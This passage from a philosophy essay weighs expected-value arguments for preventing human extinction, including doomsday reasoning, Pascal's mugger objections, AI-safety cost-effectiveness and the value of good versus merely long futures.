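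The reply holds even if lasting safety is uncertain, because the lowest possible risks count most when we average survival time over different levels of risk. A 10% chance that the risk is one in a million per century adds 100,000 expected centuries, or ten million years. For this possibility to add no more than another 8,200 years, its probability would have to be below about 1 in 12,000. The essay gives good reasons to doubt that lasting safety will come, but they don't justify being more than 99.99% sure that it won't.

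Another commenter thought misaligned AI alone might pose a risk of 1% to 5% a century, even if well-behaved AI also existed. The first commenter answered that well-behaved systems would already control nearly all the resources, so a rogue system would be vastly outnumbered. This may be right, but it assumes that the well-behaved systems stay reliable for as long as civilisation lasts.

Preventing a disaster is also different from postponing it. Delaying extinction by one second gives ten billion people one more second each, or about 317 years of life in total, however long the future could have been. The 20 centuries in the earlier example depend on humanity facing the low later risk once it has escaped this century's danger.

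A more general argument for pessimism starts from the fact that we live early in our civilisation's history. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, suppose that the universe contains many civilisations, some of which die young while others grow perhaps a million times larger. If many civilisations grew this large, almost everyone would live in the later stages of a large civilisation. Our living early is therefore evidence that few civilisations grow this large.

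If we start by assuming that every fraction of civilisations growing large is equally likely, this evidence lowers our own chance of growing large from 50% to about 7%. The chance can fall to four in a million under less favourable assumptions about the number of threats, if a large civilisation is a billion times the size of a small one. Gerig and colleagues disagree among themselves about an assumption that would cancel the argument.

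Even so, the expected future remains large. A 7% chance that the population will be a million times larger multiplies its expected size by about 70,000, and a four in a million chance that it will be a billion times larger multiplies it by about 4,000. The pessimistic result therefore hardly weakens the case for protecting humanity for someone who maximises expected value. But someone who ignores tiny probabilities could be persuaded by a 7% chance and not by a four in a million chance.

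### Endless demands on the present

If a tiny change in the odds of a vast future is worth so much, there may be no limit to how much people now could be obliged to do for it. The philosopher Dylan Balfour raised this objection in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021). His mugger doesn't need magic powers, because almost anything a person does might have some minute effect on humanity's survival.

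For example, someone who feels well could be carrying a new and deadly virus. Suppose that staying out of restaurants for a year would lower the risk of human extinction by one in 10¹⁸. If there are 10²⁴ lives to come, this precaution is worth a million lives, so going out for dinner seems monstrous. The precaution is worth only a ten-thousandth of a life if there are 10¹⁴ lives to come.

Greaves and MacAskill's argument for a duty to do what is best for the far future covers only cases where the benefits are enormous, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and the action breaks no serious moral rule. This lets people refuse great sacrifices, but only if "comparatively small" isn't measured against 10²⁴ lives, since any personal sacrifice is small by that standard.

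Spending may also become less effective as it grows. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish the modest version that the standard arguments support from a more expansive one, and reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible. But diminishing returns alone don't defeat Balfour's argument. If 10²⁴ lives are at stake, a project that lowers the risk by only one in 10²⁴ is still worth as much as saving one life.

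Yudkowsky refuses to put a limit on the value of life, but he rejects arguments about existential risk that multiply tiny probabilities by huge stakes. He thinks the main risks are not tiny. He also thinks that if a project has only a minute chance of affecting humanity's fate, there should be another with a better chance of an equally large effect, and people should work on that instead. He accepts that one more dollar or one more worker changes the odds very little, but he thinks contributing resembles Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome has a tiny probability.

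This is a good reason to ignore the restaurant and work on the largest risks. It doesn't determine how much of their income or comfort people should give up for that work, so someone who accepts it may still face a very demanding morality.

### Fanaticism and ordinary risk reduction

Working to reduce a large risk slightly is no more fanatical than voting in an election that either side could win. If humanity has a 10% chance of lasting safety, a project that raises this to 10.0000001% makes a small difference to a middling probability, and even tail discounting would usually count that difference in full. But with a threshold of 1 in 100,000, tail discounting would give almost no weight to a future whose total probability is only 1 in a billion.

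The case for preventing extinction can be tested without the vast futures, by counting only people alive today. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, that saves 80,000 of them on average, at $12,500 each. This is about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets, and far less than rich countries routinely pay to prevent a death.

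Adding a few centuries of future people reverses the comparison. With Thorstad's constant 20% risk, surviving this century is worth five centuries, or 50 billion lives. AI safety then saves 0.05 lives per $100, twice as many as bednets. So even if Thorstad is right that reducing risk doesn't have astronomical value, the work is still worth doing on ordinary grounds. The weak point is the assumption that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes. If the true figure were 0.1%, bednets would be better in this model.

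The pandemic spending matches bednets only if humanity's expected future is longer than a million years. A 10% chance of lasting safety, with an extinction risk of one in a million per century, is more than enough to meet that condition. For finding the last large asteroids, the threshold is over 800 million years, which would require either a much longer safe period or a far larger population. The asteroid search therefore comes closest to fanaticism of these projects, even though astronomers understand asteroids better than anyone understands the risks from AI.

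### Why more danger can mean less prevention

People may also respond to danger by caring less about the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares an individual's risk of death, *m*, with humanity's risk of extinction, *M*. A selfish person gives next year's benefits a weight of (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*), because either event would prevent her from enjoying them. Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself, in a family that stays the same size, uses a weight of 1 − *M*, because births make up for ordinary deaths but not for extinction.

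With a 2.5% yearly risk of death, these weights imply the following discount rates:

| Yearly risk of extinction | Selfish person | Someone who cares equally about descendants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 1% |

The rise in extinction risk makes the second person ten times as impatient, although she has no pure time preference. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who become aware of a greater danger have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction, and that this makes extinction more likely.

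This makes sense for protection against distant threats. A project to stop an asteroid that would strike in 100 years is worth less if a war or pandemic is likely to kill everyone first. It makes less sense for a project that would remove the main danger. Growiec and Prettner recognise this exception. People who expect such a project to succeed will also expect a lower risk, and so become more patient. In the time of perils model, if the danger ends with the century, doubling this century's risk doubles the gain from cutting that risk by a given fraction.

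The paradox is less convincing as an explanation of why governments now spend so little on preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner themselves say that politicians behave as if the risk were close to zero, so fear of extinction can't be making them impatient. Economic models also typically use discount rates of around 5% a year, and Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of catastrophe this century would add only about 0.2 percentage points to that.

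### When survival isn't enough

All these calculations treat a longer future as a better one, but people could survive in a world of permanent misery or tyranny. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian leader who uses superintelligent AI to defeat every rival, then passes power to a system with the same goals. Such a regime could last as long as civilisation and rule an enormous population. An agent that cared only about humanity's survival might welcome the regime if it made extinction less likely.

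Existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so maxipok already counts some of these futures as unacceptable. But it only divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, so it treats extinction the same as unacceptable outcomes that are far worse.

To see how this changes priorities, suppose a good future is worth 1, extinction 0 and a bad future −1. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and this table shows the gain from improving either chance by one percentage point:

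| Chance that a surviving future is good | Gain from a better chance of survival | Gain from a better chance that the future is good |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 60% | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| 40% | −0.002 | 0.016 |

If good futures are only slightly more likely than bad ones, making the future better matters much more than making it longer. If bad futures are more likely, survival has negative expected value. If a bad future is ten times as bad as a good one is good, survival is worth having only if the chance of a good future is above 91%. Greaves and MacAskill assume that people will on average have clearly good lives. Even on that assumption, improving the future may do more good than prolonging it, depending on whether the chance of a good future or the chance of survival is easier to change.

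The argument also assumes that creating happy people is good. Many people would give up a great deal to save ten inhabited planets but very little to create ten new populations, because nobody suffers from never being born. If creating happy lives is neutral but creating miserable ones is bad, future generations can only make things worse on balance. Preventing extinction is then valuable mainly for people already alive, while preventing a long and terrible future matters as much as before.
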